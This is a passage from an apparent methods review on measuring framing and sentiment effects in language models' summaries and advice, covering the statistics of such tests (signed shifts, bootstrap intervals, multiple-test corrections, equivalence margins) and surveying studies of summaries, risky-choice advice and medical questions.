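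The judge may still treat reviews and summaries differently. The reviews averaged about 2,180 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the researchers limited each summary to 500. GPT-4o-mini would produce the same pattern if it tended to call short, plain texts neutral. Negative reviews also became neutral more often than neutral ones became negative, as one would expect if the models weakened strong opinions, whether positive or negative, or if the judge rated them as milder than they were.

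### Attempts to keep the tone the same

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies, 15 for summaries and three for fact-checking. The summary remedies included telling the model to preserve the original sentiment, having it criticise and rewrite its own draft, summarising the text in separate sections, and making negative words less likely as the model writes. They tried each summary remedy on three models and both sets of texts, which gave 90 comparisons with an ordinary summary.

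The change rate fell in 27 of the 90 comparisons, rose in 62 and stayed the same in one. More than half of the decreases were for Phi-3-mini on reviews, where all 15 remedies lowered the rate and the best reduced it from 34.5% to 22.5%. For Llama-3.2-3B on the same reviews, all 15 raised the rate, from 14.9% to between 18.9% and 26.6%.

Llama-3.2-3B's rates with the five remedies that only changed the prompt were all between 23.0% and 24.0%, although the instructions were very different. Something these runs had in common, such as longer or more detailed summaries, may have raised the rate, rather than the instructions themselves. The paper's other measurements support this explanation, because the summaries in these runs also resembled every part of the source more closely than the ordinary summaries did.

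The best remedy for Llama-3-8B on reviews was making negative words less likely, but it reduced the rate only from 14.5% to 13.6%, a difference of nine reviews out of 1,000 that could easily be chance. It also raised the share of summaries that concentrated on the beginning of the review from 7.0% to 18.4%. Because the method discourages only negative words, it might reduce the number of changed labels while making the remaining text more favourable than the source. A tester evaluating such a remedy should report the changes in each direction as well as φ.

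### Comparing models with human writers

One of the paper's peer reviewers also pointed out that human summarisers change a text's tone, so the rate at which a model does so means little without a human comparison. Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use models where hiring human summarisers would be infeasible, so the models should be judged on whether their own bias is acceptable.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC News articles from 27 models, along with summaries written by people. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was "framed", meaning that it presented the story through a particular interpretation. A linguistics expert labelled 320 randomly chosen model summaries and settled uncertain cases with a second expert.

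Cohen's kappa between the experts and the jury of models was 0.616, which by convention counts as substantial agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. But the experts considered only 77.8% of the summaries that the jury called framed to be framed, along with 16.3% of the others.

To correct for these errors, Pastorino and Moosavi gave each summary a value of 0.778 if the jury labeled it framed and 0.163 if not, then averaged the values for each model. On this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. Large models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often exceeded these rates. Models with additional training on the BBC summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it.

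The correction works well for estimating the average across all models but less well for comparing them. Suppose the jury detects 80% of framed summaries and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. The corrected estimate would be about 41% for a model that frames 40% of its summaries, but about 29% for a model that frames only 10%, because a much larger share of the second model's flagged summaries are false alarms. The true gap of 30 points would shrink to 12 in the corrected estimates. The real differences between models, and between models and people, may therefore be larger than the study reports.

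"Framed" is also a much broader category than valence. It includes using evaluative words, leaving facts out, stressing some facts, and assigning blame. In one example, a person wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model wrote of a "growing scandal". The model's wording is more negative, but it also omits which animals the study found. So a framing rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the summaries favour the good or the bad side of a fact.

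### Hotel reviews and the limits of word lists

The clearest evidence of a positive slant comes from summaries of hotel reviews. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI-generated summaries of 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 customer reviews of the same hotels. Quan and Shen scored both with VADER, which uses a word list and rules for such things as negation and emphasis to rate text from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. They presented these results to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2026.

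The difference of 0.23 is far too large and consistent to be chance, but some of it may come from the way VADER works. VADER adds up the scores of the emotional words in a text and converts the sum, s, to

s / √(s² + 15).

A text whose word scores add up to 4 gets an overall score of 0.72, and one whose word scores add up to 11 gets 0.94. A summary that gathers praise from 100 customers can score higher than a typical review because it contains more positive words, even if it is no more one-sided.

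Averaging the review scores creates another difference. If 85% of a hotel's reviews score 0.95 and 15% score −0.65, the average is 0.71. A summary that gave 85% of its words to praise and 15% to complaints could still score well above 0.9, because the good words would outweigh the bad ones within a single text.

Quan and Shen also found that the gap was larger for hotels with lower ratings and for those with few reviews. Part of the relationship with ratings is unavoidable, since a summary's score can't exceed 1 and the reviews of excellent hotels already score close to that. But the gap reached about 0.45 for low-rated hotels, whose customers have the most complaints to report. A researcher could test whether the summaries hide these complaints by listing the most common ones about each hotel and checking how many appear in its summary. Quan and Shen name the use of VADER and of a single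 website as limitations.

### Measurements of newer systems

Alessa and colleagues tested small or old models. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from the early days of ChatGPT, and the largest of the five open models had 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The systems in *Frame In, Frame Out* are older still on average and include GPT-2. The July 2026 audit by Xia and colleagues covers the summary features of three browsers in use at the time: Google Chrome, which uses Gemini, Microsoft Edge, which uses Copilot, and Perplexity's Comet.

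The researchers collected 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets and had all three browsers summarise each one. A trained classifier labelled each article and summary as negative or not. On average, 34.8% of negative articles received a more neutral summary, and 8.8% of neutral articles received a more negative one. Comet removed negativity least often, at 31%, compared with 36% for Edge and 37% for Chrome.

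The two averages have different denominators. If a newspaper published 200 negative articles and 800 neutral ones, about 70 summaries would lose negativity and about 70 would gain it, so the total number of negative texts would stay about the same. In the articles that Xia and colleagues collected, the losses outnumbered the gains, and the summaries were significantly less negative overall. However, the classifier did not distinguish positive from neutral texts, so it would have missed a summary that made neutral news sound good.

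A language model also rated anger and fear. The browsers reduced anger in 56.1% of angry articles and added it to 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear in 21.2% of fearful articles and added it to 11.7% of the others. For Comet, the two fear figures were almost equal, at 17% and 14%. A single score for negative tone would not have shown this difference between anger and fear, which could matter for medical advice, where a patient is more likely to be frightened than angry.

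## Computing the effect and separating it from chance

A tester has written 200 decision questions, each with its own fact sheet, and gives a model the gain and loss versions of each in separate conversations. The model has to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Its answers to the two versions differ in 60 of the 200 pairs. In 45 of these, the model is more cautious under loss wording, and in the other 15 it is less cautious. "More cautious" means further from recommending the action, so "no" is the most cautious answer, followed by "uncertain" and then "yes".

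These invented results suggest a framing effect, but models also change their answers when the question stays the same. The tester therefore asks every version a second time. In 48 of the 400 repeats, the model gives a different recommendation from its first.

### Four measures

Let n be the number of questions, and let gᵢ and lᵢ be the model's recommendations for question i under gain and loss wording. Let gᵢ′ and lᵢ′ be its recommendations when the tester repeats each version. The indicator I[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

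- Category-change rate: C = (1/n) × Σ I(gᵢ ≠ lᵢ)
- Direct reversal rate: R = (1/n) × Σ I(one of gᵢ and lᵢ is "yes" and the other is "no")
- Signed shift: S = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ, where sᵢ is +1 if the model is more cautious under loss wording, −1 if it is less cautious and 0 if the recommendations match
- Same-wording disagreement: D = (1/2n) × Σ [I(gᵢ ≠ gᵢ′) + I(lᵢ ≠ lᵢ′)]

If four of the 60 changes go directly between "yes" and "no", the results are as follows.

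| Measure | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Category-change rate | 60/200 = 30% | The direction of the changes, and how many are due to chance |
| Direct reversal rate | 4/200 = 2% | Every move to or from "uncertain" |
| Signed shift | (45 − 15)/200 = 15 points | Changes in opposite directions, which cancel out |
| Same-wording disagreement | 48/400 = 12% | Whether an answer that survives repetition would also survive rewording |

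Counting only direct reversals would miss 56 of the 60 changes. The category-change rate includes all 60 but treats them alike. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, criticise a similar measure, the rate at which models change their answers when a user disputes them, because it does not distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in.

The signed shift shows only the net change, as does the gap between two groups of people. If 100 recommendations had moved each way, it would be zero, although the model had changed its advice on every question. When a model can answer only "yes" or "no", the signed shift equals the gap in percentage points between how often it recommends the action under the two wordings, so it can be compared directly with the percentage-point gaps from experiments on people.

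### Allowing for chance variation

A model that took no notice of valence would still have a category-change rate of about 12% in this test, because it disagrees with itself that often. The observed 30% is 18 points higher. It is tempting to conclude that the wording changed the advice on 18% of the questions, but the subtraction does not show that. Consider a single question to which the model answers "yes" with probability p under gain wording and q under loss wording, and otherwise "no". The expected rates are

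disagreement between wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

same-wording disagreement = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

and the difference between them is (p − q)².

How much more often answers disagree across wordings than within the same wording is good evidence that wording matters, but a poor measure of the size of the effect. Suppose the model recommends an operation in 70% of conversations under gain wording and 50% under loss wording. Two answers then disagree 50% of the time if they come from different wordings, and 46% of the time on average if they come from the same wording. The excess is only 4 points, although loss wording makes the model 20 points less likely to recommend the operation. An excess of 18 points could mean that the advice switches completely on 18% of the questions and stays the same on the rest, or that the probability of a recommendation shifts by about 42 points on every question.

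The signed shift does not need this subtraction, because chance changes are as likely to go one way as the other. If all 60 changes were due to chance, about 30 would go in each direction. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur fewer than two times in 10,000. This comparison of the two directions is McNemar's test.

Repeating the identical question also fails to capture variation caused by wording. The gain and loss versions differ in wording as well as valence, and a model may react to any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a model's answer changed in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1%. In another experiment, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model had effects larger than the variation between repeats, but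 12 of those 14 effects were not significantly larger than the effects of paraphrasing.

The tester should therefore add a paraphrase that keeps the valence, such as a second gain version, and compare its change rate with the 30%. The paraphrase should alter about as many words as the switch from gain to loss does. On one of the tasks Yang and colleagues tested, harmless paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 6% of answers, while those that altered 60% of the text changed 14%. A gain-loss pair often differs only in a number and the word "not", so comparing it with a complete rewrite could hide a real effect. *Framing Matters* (2026) applies this kind of baseline to three types of framing. One of them, vivid narration, changed answers no more often than paraphrasing did.

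### Confidence intervals and resampling scenarios

Another 200 questions would not have given a signed shift of exactly 15 points. To find out how far the result could vary, the tester treats each pair's score of +1, −1 or 0 as one observation. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

0.30 − 0.15² = 0.2775

The standard error, which measures the typical error in the average, is √(0.2775/200), or 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 8 to 22 points.

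This calculation assumes that the 200 pairs are independent, which is reasonable if each has its own fact sheet. But if the tester had written only 50 fact sheets and paraphrased each pair four ways, the paraphrases of one scenario would tend to give similar results. In the worst case, all four would always agree, leaving only 50 independent observations, and the interval would run from just above 0 to just under 30 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage.

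A method called the bootstrap handles grouped data without a special formula:

1. Draw scenarios at random from the test until there are as many as in the original, allowing the same scenario to come up more than once.
2. Include all the responses that belong to each scenario drawn: both wordings and every paraphrase and repeat.
3. Calculate the signed shift for this new set.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

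Zhang and colleagues resampled their 240 scenarios 5,000 times, keeping all the models and probability levels for each scenario together. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, likewise resampled whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

Resampling single responses gives a misleadingly narrow interval. If the tester asked each of the 200 pairs ten times and treated the results as 2,000 independent pairs, the interval would shrink to about 13 to 17 points. But the extra answers come from the same 200 questions, so they measure only the variation between repeated answers, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise. They don't measure how much the result would vary with a different choice of questions, which the paper calls data noise.

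*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports values of Cohen's d above 30. They are this extreme because the calculation used three reruns of the same test as its sample, and the reruns hardly differed. The paper warns against interpreting these values as ordinary effect sizes and recommends comparing the paired items instead. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge a related limit: their intervals mainly cover repeated runs of the same prompts, not new scenarios.

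Repeating each question narrows the interval, but only up to a point. In the 200-pair example, the 12% same-wording disagreement accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.2775 variance. Averaging K answers to each version divides the 0.12 by K and leaves the other 0.1575 unchanged. The interval is ±7.3 points with one answer per version, ±6.0 with four, and ±5.5 with an unlimited number. Doubling the number of scenarios to 400 and asking each version once would narrow it further, to ±5.2. Wang found that prediction noise was the larger part of the variance in many comparisons between models, and repeats help more in those cases.

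If another model sorts free-text answers into "yes", "no" and "uncertain", its errors and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that standard errors that ignored such variation were 53–70% too small in the applications it examines.

### Why temperature 0 still requires repeats

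Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token, a model often gives different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to servers processing several users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and the order affects the total because computers round each intermediate result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

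The rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Only 62 of 32,640 token choices changed, all of them near-ties. But one changed token can change the rest of an answer. When a model wrote out solutions to maths problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed somewhere between the two conditions.

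Many such differences would not affect a recommendation, but some do. Zhang and colleagues found that repeats of the same wording disagreed about 7% of the time even at temperature 0. Checking one prompt can't rule out the problem, because Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the rounding differences disappeared completely at some text lengths and returned at others. Since server load varies, it makes sense to spread the repeats over time and mix gain and loss questions, so that a busy hour doesn't affect one wording more than the other.

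Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes what the test measures. For example, a model that gives one-word answers might say "yes" 60% of the time under gain wording and 45% under loss wording. At temperature 0, it would always say "yes" under gain wording and never under loss wording, so the 15-point gap would become a 100-point gap. If the figures were 95% and 55%, it would always say "yes" under both wordings at temperature 0, and the 40-point gap would disappear. The tester should run the model at the temperature people will use and average over repeats.

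### Correcting for many tests

By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Comparing gain and loss wording for seven models in four subject areas takes 28 tests. If wording had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 76% chance of at least one significant result. Kaplan checked how often such false positives occur by comparing 40 versions of models with themselves. On one set of questions, two of the 40 comparisons appeared to show a difference, which matches the 5% expected by chance.

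A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The simplest way to account for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold for p-values by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues ran tests in groups of 12, so they required a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004.

Holm's correction, which Zhang and colleagues used, protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni's does but misses fewer real effects. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With three p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the thresholds are about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass, whereas only the first would pass under Bonferroni's correction, which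 compares every p-value with 0.017.

A correction for multiple tests works only if the tester counts every test, including those that showed no effect. It also helps to name one main comparison in advance, such as the signed shift across all topics, and treat the rest as exploratory. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language model evaluations, can calculate paired and clustered confidence intervals and apply the correction.

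### Equivalence testing

A nonsignificant result does not show that wording has no effect, because a small test can easily miss a large effect. To show that an effect is too small to matter, the tester first chooses the smallest shift that would matter, called the equivalence margin, m. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out shifts of +m or more and the other to rule out shifts of −m or less. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

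The tester has to fix the margin, the size below which a shift counts as negligible, before seeing the data. Otherwise, someone who finds a shift of 8 points can decide that anything under 15 is negligible. The tester should also have a reason for the number. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gaps between better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and also gives results for margins of 3 and 7. For translation quality on a 100-point scale, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points, which is less than the usual disagreement between human raters.

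For advice, the margin should depend on the consequences. If 1,000 patients ask about an operation, a signed shift of 10 points means wording could alter the recommendation for at least 100 of them. A tester who finds that unacceptable needs a smaller margin.

The table applies a 10-point margin to the 200-pair example and to two other ways the 60 changes could have split.

| Towards caution / away from it | Signed shift | 90% interval | Conclusion |
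|---|---|---|---|
| 32 / 28 | 2 points | −4 to 8 | The shift is smaller than the margin |
| 45 / 15 | 15 points | 9 to 21 | Inconclusive |
| 52 / 8 | 22 points | 16 to 28 | The shift is larger than the margin |

The example's interval excludes zero, so loss wording does make this model more cautious on average. But the interval extends both below and above 10 points, so the test can't show whether the shift is large enough to matter by the tester's own standard. Chandramouli and Gernand, who also set a 10-point threshold, would still label this result "swayed", because their rule requires only that the estimate be at least 10 points and that its interval exclude zero.

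Before starting, the tester can estimate how many pairs an equivalence test needs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for paired tests in which the true difference is zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × C / m²

C is the category-change rate and m the margin, both as fractions. With a 30% change rate and a 10-point margin, n is 186. This gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but both have to succeed, and an 80% chance of that requires about 257 pairs. The example's 200 pairs would have had only about a 65% chance of showing equivalence even if the true shift were zero. If the true shift were 5 points, still well inside the margin, an 80% chance would require about 740 pairs.

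### Sample sizes for studies on people

Studies of the user effect usually compare two separate groups, so differences between people add to the noise. Suppose a proportion p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other would choose the operation. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. To tell 50% from 60%, the researcher needs about 385 people per group, or 770 in total. To tell 50% from 55%, the figure is about 1,560 per group. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people.

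These numbers apply if the result only has to hold for the decisions in the study. If the researcher wants to draw conclusions about decisions in general, the number of decisions matters too. Suppose the average effect is 10 points, but it varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and every decision appears in both wordings. With 20 different decisions, the researcher needs about 630 people per group instead of 385. With fewer than eight, no number of people is enough, because the choice of decisions alone leaves too much uncertainty. A study that asks 5,000 people about one operation can estimate the effect for that operation precisely, but it gives little information about other decisions.

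### Reporting a null result

A report that wording "had no significant effect" should give the estimate, its interval, the number of scenarios, and the margin with the date the tester set it. It should also state the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Kaplan calculates this as 2.8 standard errors, the size a test would detect 80% of the time. In the 200-pair example, that is about 10 points, so a similar test that found no significant effect could easily have missed a shift of 5 points.

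If nobody set a margin in advance, the report can still give the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such a range only as ruling out larger effects, not as evidence of equivalence, and calls a result inconclusive when the range is too wide to be useful.

Readers also need to know that the test would have detected an effect. Yang and colleagues checked their method by changing a patient's gender and asking the model whether the patient was male, and 87% of one model's answers changed. A framing test could include some pairs whose facts differ, such as an operation that helps 60 of 100 people in one version and 20 in the other. If the model's advice stays the same even for those pairs, then getting the same advice after rewording is little evidence that framing has no effect.

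The report should cover the other measures as well as the signed shift. In the 32-to-28 split, the signed shift is within the margin, but rewording still changed 30% of recommendations, while repeating the same wording changed 12%. An accurate summary would be that loss wording shifted the model's average caution by less than 10 points, if at all, but rewording changed its recommendation more often than repetition did.

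## How far models' advice changes when the question is reworded

Rewording a question without changing its facts alters a language model's advice more often than repeating the question does, though the advice seldom switches from "yes" to "no". The size of the change depends on the model and the task. In recent tests, it ranges from a few points, when models answer medical questions from clinical trials, to 79 points, when one model chooses between a sure option and a gamble. But several of these tests compare versions that contain different information, so not every change in a model's answer is an inconsistency.

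### Advice on risky decisions

The test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to what people ask chatbots. It uses 2,880 prompts, each a few sentences long, built from 240 scenarios. In one scenario, a user with $20,000 in savings is considering investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. The user mentions either a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome or a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one, and asks, "What should I do?"

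Across the seven models, the recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of cases (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 34.4%). Only 0.63% of cases were direct reversals between "yes" and "no".

| Model | Category-change rate | Direct reversals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
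| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini raises the average considerably. The other six models average about 27%.

Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and most went towards caution. Of the 2,153 changes between gain and loss wording, 1,301 went from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". The signed shift is at least 27 points towards caution, even if all the remaining changes went the other way. If the answer changed for the user with the startup, it would typically go from saying the decision could go either way to saying it is a bad idea.

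Loss wording also made the advice firmer. Three annotators rated 140 pairs of responses on five-point scales without knowing which wording had produced which response. They thought responses to loss wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23), but they found no clear difference in how certain the responses sounded. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so these averages are more reliable than any single rating.

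The models' own risk scores, also from 1 to 5, changed most when success was unlikely. Loss wording raised them by 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. This pattern counts against the explanation that the models overlooked the word "not". A model that did so would treat "an 80% chance that it will not" succeed as an 80% chance of success and become less cautious, but these models became more cautious. They may have been responding to the size of the stated chance of failure, which is 80% when success is unlikely and 20% when it is likely, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

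Chance explains little of the effect. The researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and gave each version to three models three times. Recommendations differed in 34.3% of comparisons between gain and loss wording and in 7.1% of comparisons between repeats of the same wording. The researchers did not test paraphrases that kept the same valence, so they could not measure the effect of rewording alone. However, rewording alone should not shift recommendations so heavily towards caution.

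The conversational style changed which models looked most sensitive. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher category-change rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main test, but in the conversational test its rate was 14.1% and Claude's was 32.0%. The conversational test used far fewer scenarios, which may account for part of this reversal. Still, someone choosing between two models for an advice service should not rely on a ranking from a single set of templates.

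### Choices between a sure option and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand found larger effects in 11,519 choices collected from six models on a task modelled on the disease problem. Without extra information, all six models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points more often when the options were worded as gains rather than losses. Five of the six gaps were larger than the 20 to 35 points usual for people in the disease problem. However, the models had to answer immediately, and the researchers turned off Gemini's reasoning step.

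In other runs, a model could first read up to two, three or four of seven information cards. Each card had one line about each option and covered one topic: cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects or who would be affected. The table shows how many points more often models chose the sure option under gain wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
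| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

In 17 of the 18 results with cards, the gap was smaller than the same model's gap without cards. Only two, GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two cards, had a confidence interval entirely within the researchers' 10-point threshold.

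Models given cards could look less sensitive to wording simply because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, not because the models were better informed. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the gamble takes about two weeks to have any effect, and its side effects are unknown if it reaches everyone. Only the benefits card includes an advantage of gambling. Under gain wording, models with cards already chose the sure option at least 96% of the time, so the cards could hardly raise that share. Under loss wording, the cards increased the number of sure choices, which closed the gap between the two wordings.

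The cards also restated the outcomes. The benefits card described them as kept or saved and the worst-case card as lost or not saved, so a model that opened both saw a nearly complete description. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions removed more than half of the usual framing effect in people. But they cannot explain much of the fall in GPT-4.1's gap from 62 to 11 points, because when limited to two cards, GPT-4.1 mostly opened those on reliability and the worst case, and it opened the benefits card in only 12% of runs. Under loss wording, it therefore usually read about losses in both the question and the worst-case card, and still switched to the sure option.

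Another possible cause is the prompt format. Models without cards read the scenario and answered in one step, while models with cards first named the cards they wanted and then answered in a second step. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test a two-step format that gave the model no useful information, so they could not separate the effect of the format from that of the cards.

Comparing two cards with four avoids this problem because the format is the same. With four cards, the gap was 7 to 13 points narrower in four models, but 8 points wider in Qwen3 and 30 points wider in GPT-4o-mini. Under loss wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the sure option in 60% of runs with two cards but only 34% with four, although most of the cards argued for that option. So the slant of the cards does not explain every result, and giving a model more to read does not reliably make it less sensitive to wording.

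The students saw the same cards but decided how many to open, up to four. The 19-point gap between their gain and loss scenarios comes from decisions made after opening none or one. After opening two or three, they chose the sure option in 66% of gain scenarios and 70% of loss scenarios. After opening four, they chose it in 67% of gain scenarios and 61% of loss scenarios. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but both confidence intervals extend beyond 10 points, so a sizeable effect could remain.

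This does not show that reading protected the students from framing. Those who opened more cards may have been more careful to begin with. The loss scenarios also came last, when students were opening fewer cards. They opened all four in 54% of gain decisions and 34% of loss decisions. The evidence that the framing gap differed between light and heavy readers was weak, with a p-value of 0.03 under one statistical model and 0.06 under another.

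### Opposite questions about medical evidence

Framing effects look much smaller when a model is given evidence and the user rewords the request instead of the facts. Yun and colleagues gave eight models summaries of clinical trials, an average of about five per question, and asked 6,614 pairs of questions, such as how effective or how ineffective a treatment was. Another model then classified each answer by whether the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

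When a model answered the same favourably worded question twice, its two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When it answered a favourably worded version and an unfavourably worded one, its conclusions agreed 72.0% of the time. Agreement was lower across opposite wordings for all eight models.

Extra disagreement of only 4.2 points can understate how much the rewording changed the models' conclusions. With two possible conclusions, it could come from a complete switch on about 4% of the questions, or from a 20-point change in the probability of a given conclusion on every question, which would matter to patients. This calculation is rough because the models could reach four conclusions and Yun and colleagues repeated only the favourable wording.

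For single questions, agreement was 75.4% when the question was repeated and 72.4% when it was given the opposite wording, a gap of 3.0 points. In four-turn conversations, the gap grew to 7.7 points, with agreement of 78.4% for repeated conversations and 70.7% for opposite ones. But the longer conversations changed more than the wording. In the second turn, the user reported a friend's good or bad experience and mentioned online testimonials. In the last turn, the user thanked the model for a recommendation that it might not have made. The drop in agreement could therefore come from new evidence or from a tendency to go along with the user.

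The single questions are better evidence about wording. The largest effect of any question type came from the pair that asked how effective or how ineffective a treatment was, although this pair cited no friend or testimonial. The pair isn't perfectly matched, since "how ineffective" suggests that the user already has doubts. Using plain rather than technical language made no detectable difference to agreement across opposite wordings, which was 71.9% for plain questions and 71.5% for technical ones.

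### Questions that plant an assumption

Some tests described as framing studies also suggest an answer to the model. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 54,000 versions of questions about 756 situations in law, finance, medicine and robotics. In one situation, a user wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to name in the claim. The researchers ask the model whether this question is about courts, the correct answer, or consumer issues. Other versions add a premise that points to the wrong answer, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the store.

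These questions have correct answers, so the test measures whether a suggestion can lead a model into error. Checking whether advice stays the same across logically equivalent descriptions is a different test, and a model could pass either one and fail the other.

Kim and colleagues report that nine open models could have high average accuracy but score almost zero on a strict measure, which counts a situation only if the model answers every version of it correctly. A low score is likely because each situation with yes-or-no questions has at least 54 versions. If a model answered 95% of versions correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all 54 right only about 6% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, which would raise the score, but a model that is rarely misled by a suggestion could still score near zero.

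Tests with a persuasive source need similar care. Some of the questions from Yun and colleagues cited a friend, a doctor, an online article or an AI system. A doctor who knows the patient may have good reasons for an opinion, so a model that gives it some weight is not being inconsistent. If the user's assumption is false, the model should correct it, and the right answers to the two questions may then look different. But in work by Zhu and colleagues, which Yun and colleagues cite, leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half of the time.

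### The vote on who survives

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models, the most of any study covered here, but the two versions of their question are not equivalent. Both ask the model to imagine taking part in a vote in which people choose option A or option B and some may die. One version describes what happens to "you", and the other describes what happens to groups of voters. Each model answered each version 20 times, and the models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual version and 68.8% with the group version.

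To show that the versions are equivalent, Wang and Zhang list who survives under each combination of choices. But their list includes outcomes that the prompts don't state.

| Your choice and the majority's | Individual version | Group version |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, most choose A | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose A, most choose B | You survive | Everyone survives |
| You choose B, most choose A | You die | You die |
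| You choose B, most choose B | Not stated | Everyone survives |

Only the individual version states that people who choose A will survive. It gives no reason to choose B because it omits that a majority for B would save everyone. The group version includes this, but readers have to work out that A is safe. A reader who took each version literally could choose A in one and B in the other without contradiction. The individual version also emphasises personal safety, while the group version emphasises the group's survival, so this is closer to emphasis framing than to equivalence framing.

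The 64.5-point difference is therefore not an estimate of question sensitivity, although it does show how strongly models can respond to what a question leaves unstated. The 14 Claude models declined to choose in about a quarter of trials, but otherwise always picked A in the individual version and B in the group version. The three DeepSeek models hardly changed, choosing B in 25% and 35% of trials. To find out how much of the difference is due to wording, a tester would have to state all four outcomes in both versions.

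### Why reasoning models still change their advice

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so one might expect it to notice when two wordings are equivalent. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, seem to confirm this. They gave 20 models, including several partly trained versions, choices between pairs of gambles with stated payoffs. The reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, and their choices changed little when the options were reordered or switched between gains and losses. Both changes affected the conversational models, which answer more directly, and the switch between gains and losses affected them more than it affected the 360 people who answered the same questions.

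Comparisons of related open models suggest that training affects how much a model's advice changes when the question is reworded. A version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics behaved like the other reasoning models, while the ordinary version of the same size behaved like the conversational models.

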